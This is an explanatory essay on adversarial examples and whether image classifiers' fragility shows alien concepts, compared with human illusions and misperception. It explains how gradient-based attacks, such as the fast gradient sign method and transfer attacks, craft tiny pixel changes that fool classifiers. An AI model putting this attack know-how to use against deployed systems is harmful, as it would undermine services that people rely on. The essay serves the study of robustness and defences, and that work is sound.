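# Human illusions and manipulation as a reply to the claim that neural networks learn alien concepts

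## What do adversarial examples suggest about a network's concepts, and how does the reply from human error go?

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered or built to make a classifier err. The classifier is usually a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It turns a picture's pixel values into a score for each label on a fixed list and answers with the highest-scoring label. Programmers feed the network labelled photographs, often from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters until the answers are mostly right, so nobody has to write a rule for recognizing a panda.

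Networks that classify photographs well can fail badly on near copies of them. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a picture that a network correctly labelled a panda, changed its pixels by an amount too small to see, and got the answer "gibbon" with high confidence. Some people conclude that the network has learned something different in kind from our concept of a panda. Others answer that people also misperceive things and fall for manipulation, and that nobody takes an optical illusion as proof that the viewer has alien concepts. The strength of either argument depends a good deal on how the attacks work.

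### What counts as an adversarial example

Write x for a picture, f(x) for the label that the network gives it, and d for a change to its pixel values. In the strict sense, x + d is an adversarial example when

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. Researchers measure that change in two main ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes across the whole picture. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most four steps. A typical network input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in all. Changing every value by the full four steps gives an L2 length of about 6. Two ordinary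 ImageNet pictures are about 130 apart, according to Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on what adversarial examples mean for AI safety.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack needs a particular one, chosen in advance: f(x + d) = t.

The formula has no term for what the altered picture actually shows. It relies on the small budget instead, on the assumption that four steps per value cannot turn a panda into anything else. With a large enough budget, an attacker could turn any picture into any other, and the network would then be right to change its answer. Only a human viewer can judge whether the picture still shows the same thing, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) requires in its definition that the input resemble a valid one to a human. But if human judgment is the standard, people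 cannot be fooled, because any change that altered their answer would count as a real change in the picture. A study of human fragility therefore needs another standard of correctness, such as the label of the unaltered photograph.

### How attackers find them

Training relies on a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. The gradient of the loss shows whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower the loss. The training procedure makes these small adjustments many times.

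An attacker runs the same calculation with the roles exchanged. The parameters stay fixed, the gradient is now taken over the pixels, and the step goes in the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one move:

d = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss, θ the parameters and y the correct label. The attack raises each pixel value by ε if an increase would raise the loss, and lowers it by ε if a decrease would. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and bring the total change back to the allowed limit whenever it exceeds it.

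Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect of such a small step to the way many small changes add up. Take a single unit that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. No single input changes by more than ε, but the effect grows with the number of inputs. If there are 150,528 inputs, all the weights have size 0.01, and ε is 4/255, the total moves by about 24. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel one another and would typically move it by about 0.06. So a calculated change can overturn a network's answer even when random noise of the same size leaves it unchanged.

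All this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker computes the change with full access to the system's internal parameters. An attacker without that access can try a transfer attack, computing the change on another network, the surrogate, and presenting the altered picture to the target. Transfer attacks work surprisingly often, even when the two networks differ in design and learned from different photographs, though usually less well than white-box attacks. In digit-recognition experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, white-box changes caused errors on 89.4% of pictures in a standard network (one trained only on ordinary images), while changes computed on a second network caused errors on 40.9%. The gap matters for comparisons with people because nobody has the parameters of a human brain, so an attack on a person has to rely on transfer or on trial and error.

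### Adversarial training, and where robustness stands in 2026

The main defence is adversarial training. At each step the software first searches for the most damaging change within the budget, then adjusts the parameters so that the network gives the correct label anyway. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write the aim as a minimum over a maximum, which in the notation above is

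min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + d, y) ],

with the sum running over the training pictures. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the defender's. What comes out is a robust network, one whose answer small changes move less. In the 2014 digit experiments the method cut errors under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the remaining wrong answers still came with an average confidence of 81.4%.

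A network's clean accuracy is the share of test pictures it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack. Most researchers now measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by the results. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, RobustBench lists a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at an attack budget of 8/255. At the same budget, an adversarially trained network from 2018 has 44% robust accuracy. The leading network, from 2024, has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

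ImageNet is harder, and researchers test it with the smaller budget of 4/255. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested a sample of 1,000 pictures and report that Swin-L, a strong robust network, had an accuracy of 79.7% on clean pictures and 62.3% under attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a survey of 186 robust networks, reports nearly the same accuracy for the top of the leaderboard, 78.80% clean and 62.12% under attack, and notes that the leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024. Outside that leaderboard, Wang and colleagues did better, with 83.9% clean and 71.0% under attack, using a network with a billion parameters and more than a billion training pictures. The attack still overturned about 15% of that network's correct answers.

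Increasing a network's size without adversarial training does not make it robust. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reports attacks at 3/255 on three undefended versions of the vision network DINOv2, the largest with about fourteen times as many parameters as the smallest. All three fell below 1.6% average precision on an image-retrieval task. Robust networks are also less accurate. Bunzel finds that they trail standard networks of the same design on ImageNet by an average of 8.5 percentage points, perhaps because adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse.

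### The divergence inference

The argument from these failures to alien concepts, the divergence inference, rarely appears in full. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. A standard network and people give the same labels to nearly all ordinary photographs.
2. For nearly every such photograph, some change within a tiny budget makes the network give a wrong label.
3. The same change leaves people's answer where it was.
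4. If the network sorted pictures by the concept that people use, a change irrelevant to that concept would not alter its answer.
5. So the network does not sort pictures by the concept that people use.
6. A mismatch that lies so close to nearly every ordinary photograph is more than an error at the edges. The network's concept differs in kind from the human one.

Goodfellow and colleagues go as far as step 5. They wrote that classifiers with excellent test results are "not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the correct label, and have instead built a "Potemkin village" that holds up only on natural data. They do not claim that these classifiers have alien minds. They call the flaw an opportunity for repair and point out that deep networks can at least represent functions that resist attack. They also show that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness. One that was trained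 to tell handwritten 3s from 7s erred on 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of altered ones. It would be odd to credit this classifier with any concept of a 3, human or alien, so fragility alone cannot make a concept alien.

*Measuring the tendency of CNNs to learn surface statistical regularities* (2018), a summary of work by Jo and colleagues, makes a related argument. It offers two explanations of why networks do well on new photographs. Either they have learned high-level concepts, or they exploit superficial cues that training and test pictures share, such as the road under a car. Adversarial images count against the first explanation. But a network could do some of both, as people presumably do when they recognise a half-hidden car by the road it stands on.

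In a 2018 comment that Davis reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, predicted that training by gradient descent would leave "weird squiggles in the learned function", inputs that look typical but break the intended labelling. He denied that more computing power alone would remove them. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher whose research plan they were discussing, replied that with enough capacity and data, adversarial training would probably make networks robust. Later results partly support both. Undefended networks stay fragile at every size tested, but the billion-parameter network of Wang and colleagues beat the previous best by 11.4 points. However, Yudkowsky meant squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, and a fixed set of four attacks under a fixed budget does not test for those.

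Davis describes what an alien concept could look like. Engineers may believe they have trained a network to recognise birds when it has learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace", which includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds. Davis raises this as a possibility and tentatively ends up closer to Christiano's view.

A picture altered to fool one network often fools others, sometimes into the same wrong label, while human viewers notice nothing. This gives the inference some extra support, because if each network had its own random defects, such pictures would seldom transfer. Networks seem to share a way of sorting pictures that humans don't use. Progress in adversarial training counts against the inference. Premise 2 is true of standard networks, but for the best robust ones the tested attacks find a damaging change for only a minority of pictures. If fragility is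 the mark of an alien concept, then alien concepts have more to do with how a network is trained than with neural networks in general.

### The human-error reply

The reply accepts that networks are fragile and disputes what follows from it:

1. People have the concept of a panda, or of two lines being equal in length, if anyone does.
2. People nevertheless misperceive, and others can manipulate what they see and believe.
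3. Nobody infers from this that people lack the concept or have an alien one. The usual verdict is that they have it and apply it imperfectly.
4. The same standard should hold for networks.
5. So a network's fragility, too, shows an imperfect concept and not an alien one.

The reply from human error disputes premise 4 of the divergence inference, that a system with a concept will not be misled by irrelevant changes. People have concepts but can still be misled by such changes. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it shows under particular limits. According to the reply, the same distinction should apply to networks, so a network's error on an adversarial example may be a failure of performance rather than evidence that it lacks the concept.

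Several writers lean towards the reply from human error. Wiyatno and colleagues hold that the idea of an adversarial example long predates machine learning, since illusions exploit perceptual mechanisms that work well on natural inputs and fail on unusual ones. They also describe a huge gap in generalisation between people and networks, so they do not think the parallel settles everything. Buckner's *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) cites experiments on human viewers as a sign that such vulnerability "might not be so unusual, after all". Davis asks whether human vision seems steady only because nobody had known which small changes to try.

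The conclusion has a weak reading and a strong one, and it is easy to argue for the weak one and then assume the strong one. On the weak reading, fragility alone does not prove that a concept is alien. One clear case of a person who has a concept and misapplies it is enough to show this, and such cases are common. But the network's concepts might still be alien, and other evidence might show it. Similarly, robustness alone would not prove that a concept is human, since Reznik and colleagues found robust networks that still disagreed with people about which category a picture belonged to.

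The strong version of the reply holds that human and network fragility are the same in kind, so we should draw the same conclusions about a network's concepts from its errors as we draw about human concepts from human errors. This is a claim about how people and networks actually fail, and it faces three objections.

The most obvious difference is size, since human exploits may need much larger changes. Changing each pixel value by a few steps ruins a standard network's accuracy, whereas an illusion is usually a whole figure drawn for the purpose, and a swindler supplies an entire false story. Part of this gap may have nothing to do with concepts. The network's input registers every step of every pixel value and the eye does not, so people may withstand tiny changes partly because their input is coarser.

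A change computed on one network often works on others, but it is also not obvious that human errors transfer this way, either from a network to a person or from one person to another. The evidence is hard to interpret because nobody yet has the white-box access needed to compute gradients through a brain. Some researchers suspect that such gradients would reveal tiny changes to an image that drastically change what people see, while others think no such changes exist. Failing to find them by hand is weak evidence that there are none.

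Finally, a person may be able to see what is fooling them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The viewer can see the arrowheads, measure the lines and believe the measurement, even though the lines still look unequal. An ordinary image classifier gives one answer in one pass and has no separate belief to correct. A defender of the strong version would have to work out whether that is a difference in the concept, such as length or panda, or only in the rest of the system.

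## What would make a concept alien and not merely imperfect?

Both sides of the dispute distinguish imperfect concepts from alien ones but rarely define the difference. A child who calls a whale a fish has an imperfect concept of a fish. It is harder to say which mistakes would show that a learner was sorting animals by a concept no person has.

### Competence, performance and a definition

Errors do not always come from missing knowledge. Before psychologists conclude that an infant or animal doesn't know something, they check whether something else kept it from showing what it knows. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) asks researchers to do the same for machines. Native English speakers occasionally say "swimmed" or get lost in a long nested sentence because their attention or memory gives out. They know the language, so these are failures of performance,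 whereas an English speaker who cannot follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks competence.

Checks of this kind sometimes suggest that an apparent difference is superficial and sometimes that it is real. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which objects float without support, so the dropping may only show poor motor control. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which suggests that the difference from human children is real.

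An image classifier trained on ImageNet has to pick a label from its list and cannot answer "looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one", which may explain some of its odder answers. The list of labels doesn't explain other failures. Firestone describes a test by Kim and colleagues of nine convolutional networks, then the usual design for image recognition. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but they stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. It would be strange to say that they had an alien concept of sameness, since they seem to have had no concept of it. So even when an error reflects competence, the concept may be missing, half-learned or foreign.

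Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a notation that helps here. Let X be everything that someone might sort with a concept. An interpretation is a function f from X to {0, 1}, with 1 for the items that it counts as instances. One interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people hold, including the wrong ones. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables has a wrong interpretation, but a recognisably human one, and all of that person's haikus will be wrong in the same way. The contrast then looks like this:

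- In a performance error, f = f*, but some limit produces a wrong answer on the occasion.
- An imperfect concept is an f that differs from f* but belongs to F_h.
- An alien concept is an f outside F_h.

The boundary of F_h is vague because people can learn to sort things in ways that nobody does without being taught. It is also impossible to determine which f a system has from its answers alone, because any finite set of answers fits many rules. To narrow down the possibilities, researchers have to find out which patterns the system relies on.

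### Real patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, did this for image classifiers. They call any function φ that turns a picture into a number a feature. A measure of how furry the picture looks would be one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

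E[ y · φ(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst change d within the budget:

E[ min over d of y · φ(x + d) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Standard training rewards a feature only for being useful, so a network can rely on a faint texture that predicts "dog" as much as on ears or a tail.

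To find out whether such features really exist in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment in five steps:

1. They trained a standard network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. They gave every training picture a target label, either at random or by a fixed rule that turned each class into another.
3. They altered each picture slightly, until the network gave the target label. To a person it still looked like the original.
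4. They relabelled each picture with its target, so that a person would find the collection mislabelled throughout.
5. They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with their true labels.

The new network did surprisingly well, both on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet reduced to a few broad classes.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
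|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, labelled with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labelled by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is more striking, despite its lower numbers. If the rule relabelled every dog as a horse, a network that learned from the visible shapes would call real dogs horses and get nearly everything wrong. To score 43.7%, the network must have learned a good deal from the tiny alterations, and what it learned must also hold for ordinary photographs.

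In a comment that Buckner discusses, Eric Wallace objected that knowledge may simply have leaked from the first network, which had seen correct labels, into the second. Ilyas and colleagues accept this description but reply that only non-robust features could have carried the knowledge. Their reply seems right, and regardless of how the second network got the knowledge, it could use it to classify photographs that neither network had seen.

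The result supports both sides. It supports the human-error reply because the network uses real patterns in the data rather than memorised noise. When it labels an altered panda a gibbon, it is using features that usually do indicate gibbons. But people don't use these features and mostly can't see them, which supports the claim that the network sorts pictures by something other than our concept. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because the features look wrong only by a standard of similarity that people chose.

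Later work mostly confirms the original result but limits what follows from it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment on CIFAR-10 and reports 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with a fixed rule. It also tests attacks that fooled one network but not copies of it trained from other random starting points. Training on pictures altered in this way gave only 11.3% and 7.8%, close to chance. The paper calls these attacks adversarial bugs because they exploit one network's blind spots, not regularities in the data. Bugs matter mainly when attacks can change a picture only slightly. With changes limited to 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks on a standard network hardly affected the copies' answers, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255.

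The usefulness of non-robust features also depends on how the network learns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted robust and non-robust features from CIFAR-10 and trained networks on each kind alone. They used ordinary labelled training and three methods that learn from pictures without labels, for instance by filling in missing patches. Robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy that normal pictures gave under every method, while non-robust features kept as little as 31%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. These features are real regularities, but they seem to help with little besides labelling.

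These patterns can mislead a network even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard network was wrong and a robust one right on 4.3% of 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Filtering out the finest detail corrected about a third of the standard network's errors on these. Any two networks will disagree about some pictures, so 4.3% probably overstates the problem. On another 10% of the photographs, the reverse was true. Fine patterns apparently help more often than they hurt, which is presumably why networks learn them in training.

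Under a rival explanation, many of these failures would be closer to performance errors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features therefore overlap, which is called superposition, and activating one slightly activates others. These side effects are usually small, but an attacker can nudge many unrelated features so that their effects on a target feature add up. If this is the main cause, a network might have a good panda feature and still give the wrong answer, much as someone in a noisy room can mishear a word they know.

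The evidence for this is suggestive. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made attacks more damaging. In a real image network, they could only show that adversarial training lowers an indirect measure of superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts: adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, so it stores fewer features and they interfere less with one another.

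### Buckner's third possibility

People debating Ilyas and colleagues' result tend to treat non-robust features either as noise or as real patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) proposes that some of them are artefacts, systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. Buckner's clearest example is the Doppler shift. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a naive listener may conclude that the horn has changed. Someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed. An artefact can therefore carry real information and mislead only those who don't know where it comes from.

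Buckner contrasts artefacts with real patterns that only "alien" perception can detect. Some birds have four kinds of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that most people can't. Those contrasts exist in the feathers whether or not anyone sees them.

Buckner suggests telling the two apart by studying the same data with several different methods, since a pattern that appears under all of them is less likely to be an artefact. The results of Li and colleagues serve as such a test. Non-robust features carry over between network designs but lose most of their usefulness under other training methods. This suggests they are at least partly artefacts of learning from labels, although the test can't rule out that the other methods miss something real.

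If they are artefacts, the claim that the network's concepts are alien is somewhat weaker. The naive listener has the ordinary concept of pitch and is wrong about the horn. Likewise, a network might have something close to our concept of a panda and be wrong about what a certain texture indicates. But the listener can learn about the Doppler shift and stop making the mistake, whereas an ordinary image classifier would go on making the same errors until engineers learned about the artefact and retrained it.

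If the patterns turned out to be real but invisible to us, that wouldn't show that the concept was alien either. A dog may recognize its owner by smell, while a child recognizes the same person by sight. Differences in perception matter here only when they lead to different sorting, and even then the sorting might be better than ours. Buckner points to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined before t fits "grue" as well as "green". W. V. Quine answered that evolution had made us notice the similarities that were useful to our ancestors. That gives us some reason to trust our own categories, but it doesn't show that a system with different ones has made a mistake.

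### Definitions without understanding

An image classifier can't explain what it means by "panda", but a language model can define a concept and then try to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues used this to look for concepts that no person could have. They argue that a few exam questions are enough to test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions that rules out all the human misunderstandings. If a person's interpretation f belongs to F_h, the set of possible human interpretations, and gives the correct answer to every question in S, then f must be the correct interpretation, f*.

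A system has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the questions in S correctly but its f ≠ f*. Its f must then lie outside F_h, so its concept is alien by the definition above.

The main experiment used a correct definition as the keystone. It tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model defined the concept, judged whether examples fitted it, wrote examples to order and edited examples so that they did or didn't fit. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When the definition was right, they still failed 40% of both the writing and editing tasks. They also misjudged roughly 27% of the examples, a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't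 rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

A second experiment had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classify their own output. On a scale where 0 means full agreement and 1 means guessing, the average score was 0.22, ranging from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. A model that often contradicts itself may not have any single interpretation f, human or alien.

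How much this proves depends on whether a correct definition is a keystone for people. Teachers might doubt it, since students can memorise a definition of the sunk cost fallacy and still miss the next example. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by also requiring several correct judgments before crediting a model with the concept, and this stricter requirement improved later results only modestly. But they did not give the tasks to a human comparison group, and they rely on examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. The rhyme example is convincing, but the judgments about bias are less so because they concern online forum posts on which reasonable people might disagree. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for later ones.

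### Four tests

No single experiment can show that an interpretation lies outside F_h, but four questions give evidence about it:

1. **Do the errors fall where human errors fall?** Researchers can measure this as error consistency, how far two observers err on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.
2. **Does the misleading change mean anything to people?** A change that makes a cat look slightly more like a dog counts towards an imperfect concept, and meaningless speckle counts towards an alien one.
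3. **Does more time or a second look remove the error?** If it does, the error was probably one of performance.
4. **Can the system come to recognise the error?** This means applying the correction to new cases as well as accepting it for one.

For image networks, existing results on the third test are mixed. Crawford and colleagues gave an attacked network the equivalent of a second look by randomly flipping, cropping, rotating and recolouring the altered pictures. The network returned to the right label for about 86% of the adversarial bugs, but kept the wrong label for about 95% of ordinary attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that trimming 2% from the edges of unaltered photographs removed about a third of the errors they were studying, but caused almost as many new errors on other photographs.

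To see how the tests work together, imagine two students, Ana and Ben, who learn the word "mammal" from picture cards and both get nine out of ten right. Ana thinks mammals are furry animals that live on land. Ben has unusually sharp eyes and, without realising it, relies on a faint grain that the printer accidentally left on most of the mammal cards.

Ana calls dolphins fish and bats birds, as many children do. Ben gets dolphins and bats right if their cards have the grain, but he says a cow isn't a mammal when its card doesn't have the grain. No child who knew the word "mammal" would make that mistake, so the first test already separates Ben from Ana.

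Ana's and Ben's errors also have different causes. Anyone can see why fins and wings might mislead Ana, but the printed grain that misleads Ben means nothing to his classmates. If they studied the card under a magnifying glass, they would learn about the printer but not about cows.

More time helps Ana with some cards. She takes a sea lion for a fish at first glance and then notices its fur. More time doesn't help her with the dolphin, because that mistake comes from her rule, not her eyesight. It doesn't help Ben with the cow either, because the grain is missing however long he looks.

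The teacher then explains that mammals feed their young on milk, and that dolphins do too. Ana changes her answer for dolphins and works out that whales must also be mammals, so her concept was only imperfect. Ben's case depends on how he responds. If he says that he must have been going by the print, and from then on sorts the cards by what the animals are like, he could use the ordinary concept all along and had fallen into a bad shortcut. If he repeats the definition perfectly and agrees that cows give milk, but still puts the next cow without grain in the wrong pile, it is hard to say that he means what we mean by "mammal". His ability to see the grain would not have shown this by itself, so failing the fourth test should count for more than failing the second.

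## Are visual illusions the human version of adversarial examples?

Illusions are the standard example in the human-error reply, because nearly everyone sees them and nobody thinks they show that people lack concepts. But illusions are the human counterpart of adversarial examples only if the two arise in similar ways and work on a similar range of inputs.

### Illusions as good guesses

Drivers tend to speed up in fog, perhaps because moving patterns look slower when their contrast is low. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, explain this as a sensible response to uncertain evidence. Their model uses Bayes' rule, which combines what was probable before an observation with what the observation indicates. Before any measurement, slow speeds are more probable than fast ones, and the probabilities form a bell curve centred on zero with variance P.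 The image then gives a measured speed v, with an uncertainty of variance S. For motion along a single line, the most probable speed is

v′ = v · P / (P + S).

The fraction is always less than 1, so the estimate is slower than the measurement. How much slower depends on S, the variance of the noise divided by the sum of the squared brightness differences across the pattern. Halving the contrast halves each brightness difference, which makes S four times as large.

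Suppose v = 10 and P = 4, in arbitrary units. When S = 1, the estimate is 10 × 4/5 = 8. Halving the contrast raises S to 4 and lowers the estimate to 10 × 4/8 = 5, so the pattern looks much slower even though its speed hasn't changed.

This bias makes the estimates more accurate on average. If speeds in the world follow the bell curve, the raw measurements have an average squared error of S, and the corrected estimates have one of PS/(P + S). When P and S are both 4, the correction cuts the error from 4 to 2. But the corrected estimates have a large error for the occasional faint pattern that really is moving fast.

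The full model also predicts illusions of direction. When a thin, faint rhombus moves horizontally, people see it move diagonally, but they see a fat one move roughly horizontally. Weiss and colleagues reproduced both results with one adjustable number, and no value of that number made the thin rhombus easier to judge than the fat one. They conclude that many motion illusions come from a strategy that is "optimal under reasonable assumptions", though they had no direct evidence that people's visual systems make those assumptions.

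Later experiments suggest the assumptions need some revision. In *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014) asked six people to compare the speeds of striped patterns. Lower contrast made the patterns look slower in almost every condition. However, at high speeds the effect shrank when both contrasts were low and grew when both were higher. A single expectation of slow motion can't produce both results.

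Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, question whether the expectation of slow motion is needed. They trained a small network, MotionNet, on 64,000 short clips of moving photographs in which every speed was equally common. The network still underestimated the speed of faint patterns and misjudged the direction of the thin rhombus the way people do. Rideaux and Welchman trace these errors to a link between speed and contrast in moving natural images, and their tests on people suggest that human vision relies on the same link.

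On either explanation, people see the illusion because they rely on something that usually helps. Adversarial examples are similar in this way. Ilyas and colleagues showed that a network may also be relying on patterns that usually predict the right label when it calls an altered panda a gibbon.

But a faint pattern gives a noisy observer less evidence about its speed, so even the best possible guess will often be wrong. The altered panda image still contains nearly all the evidence that it shows a panda, and people use that evidence easily. Under the Bayesian account, the human error is therefore reasonable but the network's isn't, unless the network's training gave it no reason to trust shape more than fine texture.

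### What the Müller-Lyer figure leaves intact

The Müller-Lyer illusion, the one with the arrowheads, has no comparable formula. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, list many theories, from misjudged endpoints to eye movements that overshoot, and say that no complete account exists. Several mechanisms may contribute at once.

More important for the human-error reply, the lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and knows they are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives this as the classic illustration of informational encapsulation, which means that a system such as vision can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind.

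The illusion leaves the viewer's concept of length intact. They know what it means for the lines to be equal, know how to check, and trust a ruler over their own eyes. In a passage quoted in *Beyond type 1 vs. type 2 processing*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman points out that people who learn to recognise the figure and distrust their impression of it need never be fooled by it again, although one line will still look longer.

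*Minimal theory of 3D vision* argues instead that we see the lines as equal but automatically misjudge our own experience. The concept of length remains intact on this view too, because the viewer's considered judgement is still correct.

The figure also shows a limit of one of the four tests for alien concepts, which is whether a second look removes the error. Here the error remains however many times people look, yet it has nothing to do with the concept. So an error that persists may still be one of performance.

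The figure is therefore a clear case for the weak version of the human-error reply, but it supports the strong version less. We know the viewer's concept is intact from the other things they do, such as measuring with a ruler and accepting the result. An ordinary classifier gives only one answer, so when it labels a panda "gibbon", we can't tell whether the fault is in something like a percept or something like a concept.

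A defender of the strong version could reply that the classifier should be compared with the human visual system alone, not with a whole person who can check an illusion with a ruler. That seems reasonable, but it changes the conclusion. If a classifier is comparable only to the part of us that produces percepts, it may not have concepts at all, so its errors don't show that it has either an alien concept or an imperfect human one.

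### Special figures and arbitrary pictures

Some vision scientists reject the comparison with illusions. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, call human adversarial vulnerability a myth. They apply the strict definition of an adversarial example to people and stress that the attacker must be able to start from any picture.

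In their example, they changed each pixel value in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of its range, and a standard network labelled the bananas a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, depending on which label they had chosen. They conjecture that no change of that size would make a person see a crocodile.

They then go through the images that people usually offer as human equivalents. Some are photographs that are hard to interpret, and errors on them are a normal part of perception. Others are ambiguous, like the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. In illusions, what people see does differ from what is there, but each illusion depends on a very particular stimulus. In the Kanizsa triangle, for instance, people see a triangle that nobody has drawn, but only when the shapes around it are arranged in just the right way. An attack on a network works on nearly any picture,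 whereas an illusion shows only that some pictures fool people.

This is a good objection to the Müller-Lyer figure, but it doesn't apply to every illusion. Lower contrast makes many kinds of moving patterns look slower, including an ordinary road seen by a driver in fog. That illusion is about as general as an adversarial attack, but it differs from one in two other ways. Fog changes the image a great deal, and the driver misjudges only speed and still recognizes the road.

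It is also unclear how much the rarity of illusions is due to human vision and how much to the way people have looked for them. Psychologists found most of the famous ones by noticing something odd or drawing figures by hand. Wichmann and Geirhos acknowledge that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether people have adversarial examples. A more systematic search might show that illusions are less unusual than they seem.

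### How much ordinary speech is open to illusion?

One such search used the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes what people hear. If a video of someone saying "ga" is dubbed with "ba", many viewers hear "da". Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, set out to estimate how much everyday language is open to this effect. They first tested pairs of sounds and lip movements on ten people and found ten consonant sounds that seemed vulnerable, while vowels were much harder to disturb.

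They then drew 200 common words from a collection of novels, choosing them in proportion to how often they occur. Of these, 147 contained a vulnerable sound. For each of the 147, they made a video in which the speaker's lips formed a slightly different word. Twenty new listeners misheard 24.8% of these words with the misleading video and 10.0% with the sound alone. For 17% of the original 200 words, the video raised the error rate by more than 30 percentage points.

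The effect also occurred with full sentences, which gave listeners more context. Guan and Valiant chose 32 short sentences from *Little Women* that they expected to be vulnerable and tested them on about 1,200 people online, each of whom could play a clip only once. The error rate was 32.8% with the misleading video and 13.4% with the original one. One listener heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates". For 23 of the sentences, the error rate rose by more than ten percentage points. The paper gives the size of the full sample as 300 sentences in one place and 200 in another, so these 23 make up either about 8% or 11.5% of it. The true share could be higher because the remaining sentences weren't tested.

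They also looked for more recordings like "Yanny or Laurel", which went viral in 2018 because about half of listeners heard one name and half the other. From 5,000 computer-spoken words, they picked 50 with a similar balance of high and low frequencies, slowed them down and damped some frequencies. They tested the five most promising on 15 people, who disagreed about what they heard in all five. For example, five people heard "worlds" correctly, four heard something like "yikes" and six heard "nights" or "lights".

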